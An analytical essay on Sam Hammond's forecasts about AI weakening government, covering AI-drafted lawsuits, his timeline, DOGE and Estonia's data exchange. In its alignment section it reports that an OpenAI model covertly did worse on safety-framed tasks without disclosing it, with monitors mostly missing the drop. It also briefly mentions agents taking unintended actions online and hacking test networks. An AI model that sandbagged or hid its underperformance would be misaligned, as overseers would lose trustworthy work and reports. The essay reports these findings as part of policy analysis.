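It is harder to say how much of this AI caused. Everyone gained access to the same models at once, so there is no comparison group, and Shah and Levy do not claim a causal effect. Georgetown Law's *A Response to Access to Justice in the Age of AI* points to rising household debt and to federal agencies that stopped bringing cases on people's behalf in 2025. Self-represented filings also rose 42% between 2008 and 2012, long before ChatGPT.

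Many litigants clearly use AI, but nobody knows how many of them would have gone to court without it. Software that detects AI writing can't answer that question, and its estimates of AI use vary widely. Shah and Levy's detector flagged 1% of sampled complaints in 2023 and 18% in early 2026. But Stanford HAI's *AI Might Be Flooding State Court Houses* reports that a detector flagged anywhere from 10% to 98% of the same complaints from Santa Clara County, depending on its settings. Using a method calibrated on filings known to contain AI errors, the researchers found signs of AI in more than a third.

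Other public bodies report similar surges. Local Government Lawyer's *Researchers warn of "agentic flooding" of public services with AI generated communications* reports that researchers have collected 84 cases in 11 countries where officials or credible observers blame AI for a rise in requests. Complaints to the European Ombudsman rose by 54% in 2025, and The Brussels Times' *Complaints to EU Ombudsman surge as AI chatbots reshape watchdog's role* reports that chatbots were sending people there. In Britain, the Financial Ombudsman Service's *Embracing AI's transformational impact on consumer complaints* describes caseworkers spending their time checking for invented laws. Some of the new complaints must come from people with good cases who could not have written them before. But Levy says in MLex's *AI Drives Spike In Pro Se Filings But Not Courtroom Success* that people without lawyers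 still very rarely win in court.

There is little sign so far of the predicted move to arbitration. Courts have instead begun to limit access. A Florida appeal court barred a disbarred lawyer from filing papers on his own behalf after he allegedly flooded a trial court with documents, many of them AI-generated (Hill 2026, *Disbarred attorney 'flooded' court with AI filings, panel says*). In British Columbia, an appeal judge warned litigants that courts "cannot provide an unlimited audience" to AI filings (Mach 2026, *Courts 'cannot provide an unlimited audience' to AI filings*).

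Hammond overlooks that arbitration requires an agreement between the parties. Someone who sues the police for violating her rights has no contract with them requiring arbitration, and civil rights complaints are one of the categories that grew. Arbitrators also rely on courts to make the losing side pay. If complaints keep increasing, people without lawyers may find it harder to get a hearing anywhere.

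### The timeline and its record

Hammond offers his timeline as informed speculation that might help with planning. Between 2024 and 2027, AI-generated material fills the internet, malware spreads and websites start to require proof that their users are human. AI then reaches human level, knowledge workers lose their jobs and AI lobbyists overwhelm Congress with messages. By 2035 three people can run a billion-dollar company, and regulators can no longer keep track of the economy. General-purpose robots follow, and Washington becomes "a glorified nexus of competitive contracts". In the 2040s cities reincorporate as company towns with checkpoints, militias roam the countryside, and only a few scattered private jurisdictions keep America from being a failed state.

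Only the first of these periods is nearly over, so any judgment is provisional. On synthetic content, the marketing firm Graphite estimated in *More Articles Are Now Created by AI Than Humans* (2025) that AI wrote about half of the new articles in its sample by late 2024, and that the share then levelled off. The estimate covers only articles and relies on an AI-text detector.

For malware, Hammond had in mind the Morris worm, which disabled thousands of computers in 1988. AI agents can now break into networks themselves. The UK AI Security Institute reported in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy, our hardest cyber range to date* (December 2026) that both OpenAI models had compromised a simulated company network without help in every completed run. The agents known to have strayed onto the real internet did much less. In *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations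 and internal use* (October 2026), Anthropic described Claude taking unintended actions on real websites and called the impact minimal.

Hammond took his date for human-level AI from a forecast by the research group Epoch AI. In the Future of Life Institute interview he gave its most likely year as 2029 and its median as 2036. Part III presents 2029 as the expected date, but a median of 2036 implies less than an even chance of human-level AI by then. Models have since solved famous open problems in mathematics. But when Epoch AI tested six models on tasks from its own work for *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (November 2026), none met the standard it expects of its employees on any task.

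Robots are advancing faster than Hammond forecast. He expected a single pre-trained model to replace dozens of specialised control programs, much as language models replaced separate tools for parsing and summarising text, and he said in 2023 that this might happen sooner than he had projected. Google DeepMind's *Gemini Robotics 2.5* (November 2026) reported that a humanoid robot running its models had picked and packed car parts on Mercedes-Benz production lines with 96% success. In *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (November 2026), the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis had general-purpose language models control a simulated humanoid, and the best succeeded in 61 of 100 attempts.

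| Hammond's claim | Position in late 2026 | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Most web content is synthetic, 2024–2027 | About half of new articles in one sample | Right direction, scale unproven |
| AI agents spread malware like the Morris worm, 2024–2027 | Agents break into test networks unaided | Ability has arrived, outbreak unconfirmed |
| AI-assisted lawsuits overwhelm the courts, 2032–2035 | Self-represented share of federal civil cases up from 11% to 16.8% | Strain years early, no visible shift to arbitration |
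| AI matches people on most tasks by 2029 | Solves famous problems, falls short on much professional work | Open |
| General-purpose robots, 2036–2039 | General models control robots in factory trials and simulations | Probably too late |
| Alignment gets easier with scale, 2028–2031 | A newer model hid poor work where an older one did not | Contradicted so far |

Hammond got the timing of lawsuits and robots wrong, which leaves governments less time to adapt than he allowed. His claim about alignment, or getting AI systems to do what people intend, may also be wrong about how the technology works. He argued that language models learn human concepts from human text, so they are unlikely to follow an instruction so literally that the result is disastrous. By 2025 he thought the largest models were "vastly more aligned and controllable" than those of two or three years before, but he also expected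 reinforcement learning, which trains models by rewarding results, to create many new problems.

The evidence from 2026 fits his caveat better than his forecast. In *Covert underperformance on safety research tasks* (November 2026), OpenAI gave its GPT-6 Astra model matched coding tasks. The model completed about 16% of the graded items when the work was framed as capabilities research and about 10% when it was framed as safety research. It did not disclose that it was doing worse, and OpenAI's monitors mostly missed the drop. The earlier GPT-5.6 Sol had shown essentially no gap. Astra's gap grew during reinforcement learning and was associated with ethical doubts about the tasks. Hammond may be right that models understand human values but wrong that this makes them obedient.

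In its October 2026 review of Anthropic's risk report, the independent evaluator METR agreed that the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models had been low in July. It attributed this mainly to the models' limited capabilities, so the reassurance weakens as models improve. This matters for private government because a town that relies on AI judges and inspectors would need to notice when one of them quietly stopped doing its job.

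### Choice, exit and appeal

Hammond defends private order because people can leave it. Walmart and Facebook restrict what people may say in ways that would be illegal for the state, but their customers can go to Target or X. He objects to China's system because people there have only one choice, no voice in it and no way out. He accepts Uber's passenger ratings because Lyft exists and because a rating does not affect the rest of a passenger's life.

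AI makes it more likely that private providers will sort customers by risk. Hammond gives the example of insurance, where companies do better if they can tell safe customers from risky ones. Suppose nine customers cost an insurer $100 a year each and a tenth costs $1,100. If the insurer can't tell them apart, it has to charge everyone $200 to break even. Once it can, nine people pay $100 and the tenth pays $1,100. Hammond expects AI to find such differences in all kinds of data, so that people with perfect records end up living and doing business with one another. The tenth customer can switch insurers, but every other insurer will find the same risk in her data.

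Leaving a town is also harder than changing supermarkets, because people have homes, jobs and children at school there. In Hammond's forecast for the 2040s, few people without private security go beyond city limits. He agreed with his interviewer that governments would protect people's right to choose between providers, but the governments in his forecast are too weak to do so. Citizens can vote out a government that abuses its cameras, but Hammond concedes that private surveillance built from doorbell cameras and voice assistants could be more oppressive than the state's, "because there's no one that we can appeal to to change the rules".

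Private courts raise the same problem. In the Center for Humane Technology interview, co-host Aza Raskin asked whether a start-up that took over the work of courts would answer to its venture-capital investors. Hammond replied that there might be several competing providers, or something built from the bottom up. But in consumer disputes the company usually writes the contract and picks the arbitrator, so arbitrators compete to please companies. The National Arbitration Forum, which handled large numbers of consumer debt cases, stopped taking them in 2009 after Minnesota's attorney general sued it in a public court over alleged ties to debt collectors.

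Hammond uses the Gulf monarchies as a working example of life after scarcity, since they have oil money to spend on huge projects and can import as much labour as they want. He expects America to end up with many such "micro monarchies". When he discussed the United Arab Emirates as a preview on Forethought's podcast in 2026, the host suggested that conditions might be quite different for guest workers. Hammond answered that guest workers' conditions were better there than in Qatar or Saudi Arabia. However, only about a tenth of the Emirates' population are citizens, and most other residents can stay only while they have a job or a sponsor. They are free to leave but have no say in how the country is run.

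A listener raised a graver objection in a comment on the episode. The Emirates are probably supporting the Rapid Support Forces in Sudan's civil war, the listener wrote, and by some estimates from satellite images, that force has killed about 60,000 residents of the city of El Fasher. The Emirati government denies backing it. Hammond had described the country's proxy wars in Africa as serving a more secular and liberal form of Islam. If the charge is true, a state can be pleasant for its citizens and visitors while helping to destroy a city elsewhere, and the choices open to Dubai's residents would not protect the people of El Fasher.

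### Why the order of risks matters

The timeline ends in about 2045 in Solano County, California, by then a free city of engineers and trillionaires. They have trained a model on a computer billions of times more powerful than all human brains combined, and they want to turn the model on. Hammond writes, "Besides, who's going to stop them?" He admits that this part is a little tongue in cheek, but it leads to his most serious argument, which is that early AI could make extinction more likely without killing anyone if it broke up the institutions people would need to control superintelligence later.

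Hammond thinks the break-up would have some benefits. The fall of Rome eventually made room for competing city-states such as Florence, and he expects the coming decades to be a renaissance for science. But small rival jurisdictions struggle to agree on anything, including a treaty on dangerous research. Computing power would also be so cheap by then that a government could no longer control AI through the supply of chips.

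This scenario requires national governments to erode first, which Hammond expects to take about two decades. The developments he forecast in lawsuits and robotics are already years ahead of his dates. If superintelligence is early too, it will arrive while national governments still have their courts, budgets and armies. The Pentagon's treatment of Anthropic in 2026, which Littlejohn describes in *The Rise of Techno-feudalism* as attempted "corporate murder", shows what a government can still do to a leading AI company. A government with that power could stop the engineers of Solano County if it knew what they were building.

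## Hammond's remedy and the responses to it

If governments lose functions because they adopt AI too slowly, they could try adopting it faster. Hammond promised to explain his remedy in a Part IV on the "constrained Leviathan", a state that is both capable and limited, but he does not seem to have published it. He gave the fullest version in an interview that the Future of Life Institute released in October 2023 and the Cognitive Revolution later rebroadcast. There he defined the constrained Leviathan as "limited government", but he argued that liberal rights depended on states strong enough to tax people impersonally and hold everyone to the same law.

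### Keeping up with the private sector

Hammond gives the example of a friend at the Federal Trade Commission, who was on a team of 30 that policed competition in the whole American drug industry. The friend was reading through 40,000 subpoenaed emails from a drug company's chief executive, which would take about 17 weeks of full-time work at a minute each. Hammond suggested giving the emails to a language model and asking for the five worst examples of misconduct. He argued that the commission needed such tools because the executive's lawyers would be using them. He compared this to the Red Queen telling Alice that she has to run just to stay in the same place.

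Better tools do little for an agency that cannot act on the results. Bullock and colleagues cite a 2024 field trial of a program that identified bogus companies for an Indian tax department. Inspectors confirmed that the companies did not exist, but the department had no clear process for following up, so it responded slowly and inconsistently.

Hammond therefore also wants to rebuild what he calls the government's firmware, a term for the basic software inside a device. America has no national ID, only Social Security numbers that date from 1935, and its main administrative laws are from the 1940s. He also cites the legal scholar Nicholas Bagley, who thinks American government has made a fetish of procedure. Every required step gives opponents something to sue over. Hammond mentions New York's congestion toll, which by 2023 had waited over three years for approval.

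Drivers began paying the toll in January 2025, after lawsuits had delayed it. The next month the Trump administration tried to cancel it, and in May a federal judge hearing a lawsuit over the toll stopped the administration from punishing the state for keeping it. A constrained Leviathan has to drop procedures that mostly cause delay and keep those that stop officials from abusing their power, but the right to sue can both cause delay and prevent abuse.

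Hammond also wanted at least one very fast institution. In a 2023 Politico article, he proposed a Manhattan Project for AI safety, in which the leading AI companies would do their most dangerous research together in secure data centres with government backing. He admired the original Manhattan Project because its leaders had a goal and wide discretion over how to reach it. By 2025, he was warning against building advanced AI at a secret federal site, which he thought would be dangerous and slower than leaving the work to companies.

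His advice on timing has also changed. In 2023 he wanted government to adopt AI "as rapidly as possible". In the later Center for Humane Technology interview, he said that a government that adopts a technology even a few years too early can get stuck with an inferior version. He recommended letting officials experiment first, as a university might wait to see where students walk before paving the paths. He also wants government to oversee AI labs more strictly while cancelling much of the existing regulation in most other industries.

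### Estonia's data exchange

Hammond's model is Estonia. Development economists used to talk about "getting to Denmark", and he thinks the goal should now be getting to Estonia. He still held Estonia up as a model in his February 2026 interview with Forethought. But he also discussed why states might look more like Dubai than Denmark after artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that matches people at nearly all intellectual work.

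Estonian agencies exchange data through X-Road, a system the government launched in 2001. If a benefits office needs to know whether a couple has had a child, its computer sends a request to the population register. Security servers on both sides check that the office is entitled to the answer, then sign, encrypt and log the messages. The record stays in the register, and the office receives only what it asked for. Because agencies can get information from each other, they do not have to keep asking the parents. As Hammond understands it, a birth record starts a timer that eventually triggers the child's enrolment in school. Private companies can also build services on X-Road.

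Hammond compares X-Road to a blockchain and says a missile could hit the education department without destroying its records. But X-Road connects databases without copying them, so it would not save records stored only there. Estonia relies on backups to protect such records, including a "data embassy" on servers in Luxembourg.

Hammond is mostly interested in how much X-Road automates, but it also suits a constrained Leviathan because Estonians can see online which agencies have looked at much of their data. An official who snoops on a neighbour leaves a record that the neighbour can find.

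Size alone would not stop the United States from copying the system in Estonia, a country of about 1.4 million people, since the much larger Ukraine built a similar exchange on the same technology. Hammond thinks the difficulty is history. Estonia started almost from nothing after Soviet rule, with a young population and a civil service that had something of a hacker ethic. America would have to replace systems that people already depend on and connect many separate governments. States and some cities hold birth records, while about 13,000 local districts run schools, so even Hammond's enrolment example would need agreements between them. The Privacy Act of 1974 also restricts how federal agencies share personal records, and Americans have long resisted a national ID.

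They have some reason to. In 2017 researchers found a flaw in the chips of about 750,000 Estonian ID cards, and the government had to suspend the cards' digital functions until people updated them. If one card gives access to every service, a single flaw in it can expose them all.

The United States already has a small version of X-Road. When someone applies for health insurance under the Affordable Care Act, a federal data hub checks details such as income and citizenship against records held by the IRS, Social Security and Homeland Security. The United States could probably extend this model one service at a time, but that would take far longer than Hammond thinks the government has.

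### DOGE

President Trump tried a faster approach when he created the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE) on his first day back in office in January 2025. Elon Musk led it in practice until May. Hammond, a Trump supporter according to Metacast's *Sam Hammond on getting government ready for AI* (2025), had high hopes for it. He told the Center for Humane Technology that staying in the narrow corridor would take "something like DOGE", because ordinary politics holds back dramatic reform.

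He called the results "a huge mixed bag". He thought DOGE began with USAID, the foreign aid agency, because the president had ordered a pause in foreign aid, not because Musk or his staff had anything against the agency. He also said a lot of real modernisation was going on out of sight. A friend of his had become chief information officer at the Department of Health and Human Services, where employees could not share files because their offices used different systems.

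The dates support part of his account of USAID, since Trump ordered the pause on 20 January, before DOGE moved against the agency. But Musk was hardly just carrying out instructions. On 2 February he called USAID "a criminal organization" and wrote that it was "time for it to die". A day later he boasted of "feeding USAID into the wood chipper".

Some modernisation did happen. The government had long processed its employees' retirements on paper in a former limestone mine in Pennsylvania, and in 2025 it moved applications online with help from DOGE. But the administration also closed 18F, a team that had built software for federal agencies since 2014. ProPublica reported that a DOGE engineer at the Department of Veterans Affairs had written an AI tool to pick out contracts for cancellation. The tool was adopted quickly, but it read only the first few pages of each contract and sometimes put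 the value of a $35,000 contract at $34 million. Roughly 300,000 people left the federal workforce in 2025, yet total spending rose, and by November the government's personnel chief said DOGE no longer existed as a central body.

DOGE also sought access to sensitive records across the government. In January 2026 the Justice Department admitted in court that DOGE staff had shared Social Security Administration data through an outside server that the agency had not approved. Hammond wants agencies to share data more easily and someone to have the power to reorganise them. Without courts that can intervene and logs that citizens can read, a president with that data and that power would have much of what it takes to build the AI Leviathan that Hammond fears.

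### A risk on both sides

Hammond took a bleaker view of the transition in *Ninety-five theses on AI*, which he published on Second Best in 2024. Part III of the essays had assumed that the government would barely adapt. In the theses, he expects an intelligence explosion to bring state collapse or regime change "even under best case scenarios". He opposes extra layers of oversight that would slow the government's own use of AI, and he says Congress will need to legislate at a pace "not seen since FDR". Congress passed 15 major laws in Franklin Roosevelt's first hundred days, compared with fewer than 300 laws of any kind in all of 2023 and 2024, one of the lowest totals in decades.

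A regime can change without collapsing. Hammond counts the presidencies of Lincoln and Roosevelt as refoundings of the American republic, and he saw Trump's administration as an attempt at another. So his remedy would preserve limited government, though not necessarily in its current American form.

In their March 2025 paper, Bullock and colleagues describe dangers on both sides of the corridor. AI could help a state watch and control its citizens until it becomes a "despotic Leviathan". If AI spreads faster among individuals and private groups, it could lead to an absent Leviathan. Both could happen in different parts of the same society. For example, a government agency may be able to analyse every payment in the country but unable to follow how billions of AI agents arrange their users' finances.

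The paper follows these effects from individual decisions to elections. One example is tax audits. The Internal Revenue Service audits many low-income workers who claim the Earned Income Tax Credit, partly because their returns are simple enough for an old automated system to handle. Black single mothers are among those most affected. A more capable system could consider a family's circumstances and also handle the complicated returns of the rich. But officials might be unable to explain its decisions and could not punish it for bad ones. If many agencies used the same model, it could make the same mistake in all of them.

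Bullock and colleagues also give a real example of the perfect enforcement that worries Hammond. In 2022 Tesla recalled nearly 54,000 cars because their driving software rolled slowly through stop signs, as people often do. They attribute the behavior to training on human driving, but Tesla had programmed it deliberately. The example still supports their point, because a single recall stopped a practice that police have never managed to stop among human drivers.

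AI could also change the structure of agencies. The sociologist Max Weber described bureaucracy as a hierarchy of offices with fixed duties, written records and trained officials. AI agents could fill those offices, or one large system could replace the whole hierarchy and copy itself to handle each case. Either way, fewer officials would deal with the public, and control could pass to the few people who run the software. This is a serious problem for Hammond's remedy, because adopting AI rapidly to save a weak state could make that state despotic.

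For elections and policymaking, Bullock and colleagues consider "digital twins", programs that predict what a citizen would want and speak or vote for her when she lacks the time. They suggest that a twin that represents her interests correctly 99% of the time might be a reasonable proxy. That depends on whether the errors cancel out. If 50.4% of citizens support a measure, and the twins wrongly vote against it for one supporter in 100 but make no other mistakes, recorded support falls to 49.9%. The measure then fails even though more than 99% of the twins voted correctly. Bullock and colleagues also ask whether people who hand over their vote lose the chance to take part in democracy.

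Its recommendations combine technical and political measures:

- Agencies should use privacy tools that let them check a fact without seeing a person's whole record, and governments should fund research into explaining AI decisions.
- Human officials should work alongside AI and oversee it, and AI bureaucrats should remain accountable to elected politicians.
- Lawmakers should update antitrust law and the rules for private uses of AI.
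- Governments should plan for several possible futures and try out new institutions on a small scale, including online forums where very large numbers of citizens can deliberate.

The paper gives no costs and few priorities. Bullock and colleagues want strong privacy protection but also "authorized privacy piercing" for public safety, and they leave open the difficult question of who would authorise it.

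The paper drops Hammond's forecast that liberal governments will weaken overall. It also treats misaligned AI inside government as a real danger, whereas the essays mostly assume that AI does what its users ask. The biggest change may be that citizens get new ways to influence the government they have, in addition to their main protection in the essays, which is to leave one private provider for another.

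### Replies to Hammond

*The Shattered Leviathan*, a reply to the paper, argues that Hammond's remedies work only on people who respond rationally to power and legitimacy. An apocalyptic cult might want to destroy the state rather than control or escape it, which the reply calls a third way out of the corridor. It is hard to see how this differs from the other two, since a successful attack would leave the state absent and a failed one could frighten the government into despotism. But the reply does identify a gap in the remedies, because penalties do not deter people who want everything to end. A government has to catch them before they act, which takes more surveillance than policing ordinary crime does.

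TechFreedom's *AI and State Capacity*, a podcast episode about the essays with Hammond as the guest, lists "Public Choice Theory vs. the AI juggernaut" among its topics. Public choice theory explains what governments do by the interests of the people in them, which suggests a difficulty for Hammond. Agency heads may lose staff and budgets if they automate, and companies that profit from existing procedures will defend them. Hammond hoped that DOGE could overcome this resistance because it stood outside the usual political constraints, but those constraints also protect citizens.

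Daniel Barcay and Aza Raskin, the hosts of the Center for Humane Technology interview, had a more basic objection to Hammond's description of the Industrial Revolution as a "package deal", in which free markets produced rapid growth and the new harms it brought led to regulators and welfare states. Barcay worried that people who think this way will overlook their own power to make a transition go "radically better or radically worse". Raskin accepted that technology changes the board people play on, but said they could still choose which game to play.

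Hammond replied that human choices matter a great deal at certain moments, but that even a good surfer needs a wave. He said an interviewer had asked Kevin Roberts, the president of the conservative Heritage Foundation, about superintelligence. Roberts liked the idea of 10% economic growth but did not want humanity to become post-human. Hammond argued that Roberts might not be able to have that growth without humanity becoming post-human.

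Raskin then asked how the Industrial Revolution could have gone badly wrong. Hammond mentioned nuclear war and a Europe under Nazi or Soviet rule. His answer supports much of the objection. Sweden, Nazi Germany and the Soviet Union all had factories, so industrial technology did not determine what kind of state a country had. It put pressure on all three to change, and that pressure may be the only thing that necessarily came with it.

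Hammond treats some parts of AI's future as open. Barcay quoted one of Hammond's ninety-five theses, that building a unified superintelligence is "an ideological goal, not a fait accompli". Hammond agreed that it would be safer to build AI as a set of tools, and said that few enough companies and countries could build superintelligence in the near term that they should be able to coordinate.

### Wider arguments about liberal government

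Goldstein and Salib were answering longtermists, who study how present choices affect the far future, but their case for liberalism also bears on Hammond's argument. Many longtermists think humanity has a narrow path to a good future and that small mistakes could be permanent. Goldstein and Salib reply that these longtermists underestimate markets and democracy, which have kept liberal societies going despite similar predictions of disaster. In their Forethought interview, they start from the "null hypothesis" that today's liberal institutions may already provide most of the answers. Hammond's null hypothesis in Part III was that AI would be at least as destabilising as the printing press, so each side puts the burden of proof on the other.

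The historical record is less reassuring than Goldstein and Salib suggest. Many European democracies fell between the world wars, and those that survived industrialisation had to change a great deal. Bullock and colleagues point to social security and collective bargaining, which helped democracies cope with mass movements. Goldstein and Salib could count these reforms as successes for liberal institutions, while Hammond could count them as regime changes. Hammond and his critics agree more on method, because Goldstein and Salib prefer improvements at the margin to a detailed design for the future, and Hammond distrusts anyone who claims to know how things will turn out.

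Hammond's colleague Dean Ball shares more of his outlook. Ball opens *Before Leviathan Wakes* (2026) by describing an irreconcilable tension in his politics between libertarianism and conservatism, and he regards himself as mostly a libertarian, though one who has thought about what a state is for. In an interview with Robert Wiblin, he worried about imbalances of power if AI companies reach values of $50 trillion, so he would probably accept Hammond's warning about private power. But he also said that democratic government is "sort of meant to be reactive", meaning that the people are supposed to want something before the government does it. Bullock and colleagues, by contrast, call for a government that anticipates problems.

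Waiting keeps officials from imposing solutions to problems nobody has. It works badly when the first disaster is very large, or when the change weakens the institutions that would have to respond. Hammond's advice to pave the paths people already use is also reactive, and much of what he asks for, such as working computer systems and shorter procedures, would help a government react in time. He and Ball may disagree more about how much government must rebuild before it acts than about when it should act.

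Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan would probably dispute the pace of change Hammond expects. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026), they call AI transformative and expect it to keep improving quickly, but argue that the speed of its effects will depend more on how fast people and organisations change than on what AI can do. They also see a widening gap between AI's performance on tasks with checkable answers and its performance on open-ended ones. They might still accept much of his remedy, since they call for institutional reform and consider society's resilience the most neglected defence against AI risks.

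If companies are as slow to reorganise as governments, the private sector may not pull ahead as Hammond expects, and officials will have more time to adapt. But individuals can use AI without reorganising anything. Someone with a grievance can already draft a lawsuit with a chatbot, while the court needs new rules, software and staff to keep up.
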